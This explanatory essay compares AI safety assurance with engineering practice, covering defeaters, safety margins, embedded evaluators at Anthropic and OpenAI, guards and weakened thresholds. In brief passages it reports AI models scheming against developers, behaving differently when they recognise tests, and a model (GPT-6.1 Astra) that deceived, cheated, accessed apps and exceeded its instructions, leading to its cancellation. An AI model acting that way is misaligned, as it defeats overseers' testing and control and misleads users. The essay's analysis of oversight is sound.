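The practice AI developers have taken furthest is writing down what would invalidate a justification. The EU's code requires such a list, and Anthropic's August risk report contains one. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend a stricter version from their work on critical systems such as aircraft controls. They use assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Critics can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any step of the argument, and the case is unfinished until its authors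 have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a remaining risk. For example, the doubt that a model may do better with tools the testers lacked would stay attached to the test result it calls into question, and reviewers could return to it when such a tool appeared.

Someone also has to act on a list of conditions. The Shuttle's booster manager, for example, waived a formal launch constraint for six flights in a row.

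The practice of using a separate safety factor for each uncertainty has only partly carried over to AI. The EU's code names three uncertainties that a margin must cover but lets companies combine them in one figure. Structural engineers calculated their partial factors from measured variation and a target reliability. AI developers have few such measurements and no agreed target, and all twelve companies assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Separate figures based on judgement would still be useful, because a reader who thought the testers had missed more than the company assumed could correct that figure without changing the others.

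### Independent evaluators

After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted people with no stake in the launch schedule to control NASA's technical requirements. A similar arrangement for AI would need reviewers who have the same information as the developer, are independent of it, and can delay a release. In 2026 the two leading American developers began to meet the first of these conditions, access to information.

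Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access matters. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model.

METR's access at Anthropic has grown. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that, for a review of Anthropic's February risk report, the evaluators saw five passages that the company had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent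 evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms:

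| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside the company |

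Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but agrees that it falls short.

The restriction on internal models is serious because new abilities appear in those models first. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes directly to that committee. In 1986, by contrast, the officials in charge of Challenger's launch never heard about Thiokol's objection.

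*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Ties like these might disqualify an accountant from an audit.

The best reply is that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's models might already have crossed the threshold for accelerating AI research. METR also used its right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted important evidence. This is good evidence of independent judgement, but it does not answer the complaint about authority. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers. METR can only assess and report, much as NASA's chief engineer and head of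 safety could object to a launch in 2006 but not stop it.

### Where AI differs from a structure

Engineers have usually set safety factors by watching what failed and what survived. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from them. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because three years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 63%. Near misses are more common and could fill part of the gap if companies reported them all. They would help engineers find weaknesses, but estimating the chance of a disaster from the number of near misses would require a further assumption.

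There is also no agreed list of ways an AI system can fail, whereas a structural engineer can check a rod for snapping, yielding and buckling. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already named. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes one such risk. OpenAI's first framework did not cover scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, and researchers later found signs of that ability in OpenAI's models.

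Pistillo proposes that standards bodies break each dangerous ability into smaller skills that a model would need first and that evaluators could test for. This would give earlier warning and let outsiders compare companies. It would fail if a model could gain the dangerous ability without first learning one of the listed skills.

Attackers look for the weakest safeguard, unlike the wind loads that engineers design buildings to withstand. If a safeguard blocks 99% of misuse attempts, someone who tries 100 different approaches, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who succeeds can then repeat the method and share it. The average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the safeguard will hold up.

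According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the nuclear industry plans for attackers by defining "design basis threats", the worst attacks that a plant must withstand. An AI developer could similarly specify the skill, time and money of the attackers its safeguards must defeat. Outsiders could then test whether the safeguards meet that standard, though meeting it would give no assurance against more capable attackers.

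Copies of a model share its flaws. If two independent checks each miss one dangerous action in 100, together they miss one in 10,000. If both checks are copies of the same model and have the same blind spot, they still miss one in 100. Using a separately developed model for the second check should help, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming that the two will fail independently, and say it is hard to measure how much the second one adds.

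Because copies of an AI model are identical, a test of one applies to every copy that runs in the same way. Airframes built to the same drawings vary in strength, so one that passes its test may be stronger than others. A developer can also simultaneously repair all the copies of a model that it hosts.

Passing a test is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a steel beam, because some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

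### Arguments over what to borrow

Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to adopt the whole process of safety engineering, starting with a definition of the system and its surroundings. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own, because whether software is dangerous depends on what it controls. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Software-related crashes came from faults in the requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor.

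They also doubt that more testing of the current kind would be enough. Aircraft systems may have to keep the most dangerous failures below one per billion hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies of an AI system running at once would still need 34 years. Aircraft makers rely instead on understanding how their systems work, and nobody yet understands large AI models that well.

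Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the model with guards, simple components that check its actions and block unsafe ones. A reactor's automatic shutdown works this way, responding to a few measurements such as pressure without needing a detailed picture of the core. But a guard needs a clear definition of what is safe. An engineer can write one for an AI agent that makes payments, for example by capping the amount, but this is much harder for a chatbot that answers biology questions. They suggest working through representative uses in detail, which would at least show where guards are practical.

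Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a limit on risk for a defined use and setting. They say AI companies use the term for arguments with no measurable limit, or with limits the companies chose themselves. The paper cites Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable.

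For comparison, they list the levels that engineers use for safety functions such as emergency shutdowns:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A safeguard that stops 99% of attackers would be on the border between levels 1 and 2. The comparison is imperfect because these levels assume that engineers can define the function and estimate how often it will fail, which is difficult when attackers adapt. A general-purpose model also has no single use to assess, and waiting for one would leave its most dangerous abilities unchecked. This is a good reply for a chatbot on general release, but a weaker one for the military systems that Khlaaf and Myers West mainly discuss,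 where the use is known. Their objection to companies setting their own limits applies in both cases.

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's first policy with risk limits in other industries. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the highest tolerated risks ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. One of Anthropic's tentative thresholds for its fourth safety level was the point at which misuse of AI became as great a risk as all other sources in the same field. For a biological catastrophe, the paper put this threshold at about 1 in 100 a year, 100 times the most lenient industry limit.

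This overstates the gap, because the threshold described the risk before Anthropic added the next level of safeguards. Anthropic would have applied those safeguards to a model above the threshold, which would have lowered the risk to the public. But a model just below the threshold would not have received them.

Advocates of safety cases see them as a way around vague thresholds. Pistillo wants developers to write one at several stages of a model's development and use the results to update their policies. The obvious objection is that the company writes the argument for its own product. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour safety cases, say the main hazards are complacency and confirmation bias. They recommend having people write counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. Anyone writing a good counter-case would need inside access, so this remedy depends on evaluators like those now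 at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Others doubt that anyone can fix thresholds in advance, and Anthropic made a similar argument about safeguards when it rewrote its policy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues, however, warn that if every company measures its risk against its competitors', one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to follow.

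The safety factors in building codes are fixed for anyone designing a building today, but committees revise them every few years. AI thresholds could follow the same compromise if someone other than the company about to release a model controlled the revisions.

### Standards under pressure

AI companies currently revise their own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues compared versions of two policies and found that both had become weaker in places, without a clear explanation. An earlier Google DeepMind policy gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and let the company consider how much risk a model added beyond its competitors' models. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but it had dropped the commitment by August. Anthropic,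 by contrast, published its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

Weakening a safety rule is sometimes justified. The Air Corps had years of flight experience when it settled on a safety factor of 1.5. An AI company may have learned that its first threshold was badly chosen, or may be stricter in private than in its published policy. The timing of a change is better evidence of whether it was justified. NASA's managers accepted deeper O-ring erosion after they had seen it, so each new limit reflected the latest damage. If a company relaxes a threshold just as a model approaches it, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the company adjusted the limit to fit the model.

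OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

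OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company under strong commercial pressure can stop a planned release. It does not show that capability buffers work, because the model failed on its behaviour, not on how close its abilities were to a threshold. The commercial loss was also limited, because customers already had a recent model. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

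Outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" how high the bar was or how far the model fell short. Suppose OpenAI had announced beforehand that a model may deceive its users in at most 1% of a fixed set of test tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra had done so in 3%. Anyone could then have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same limit or whether OpenAI had changed it.
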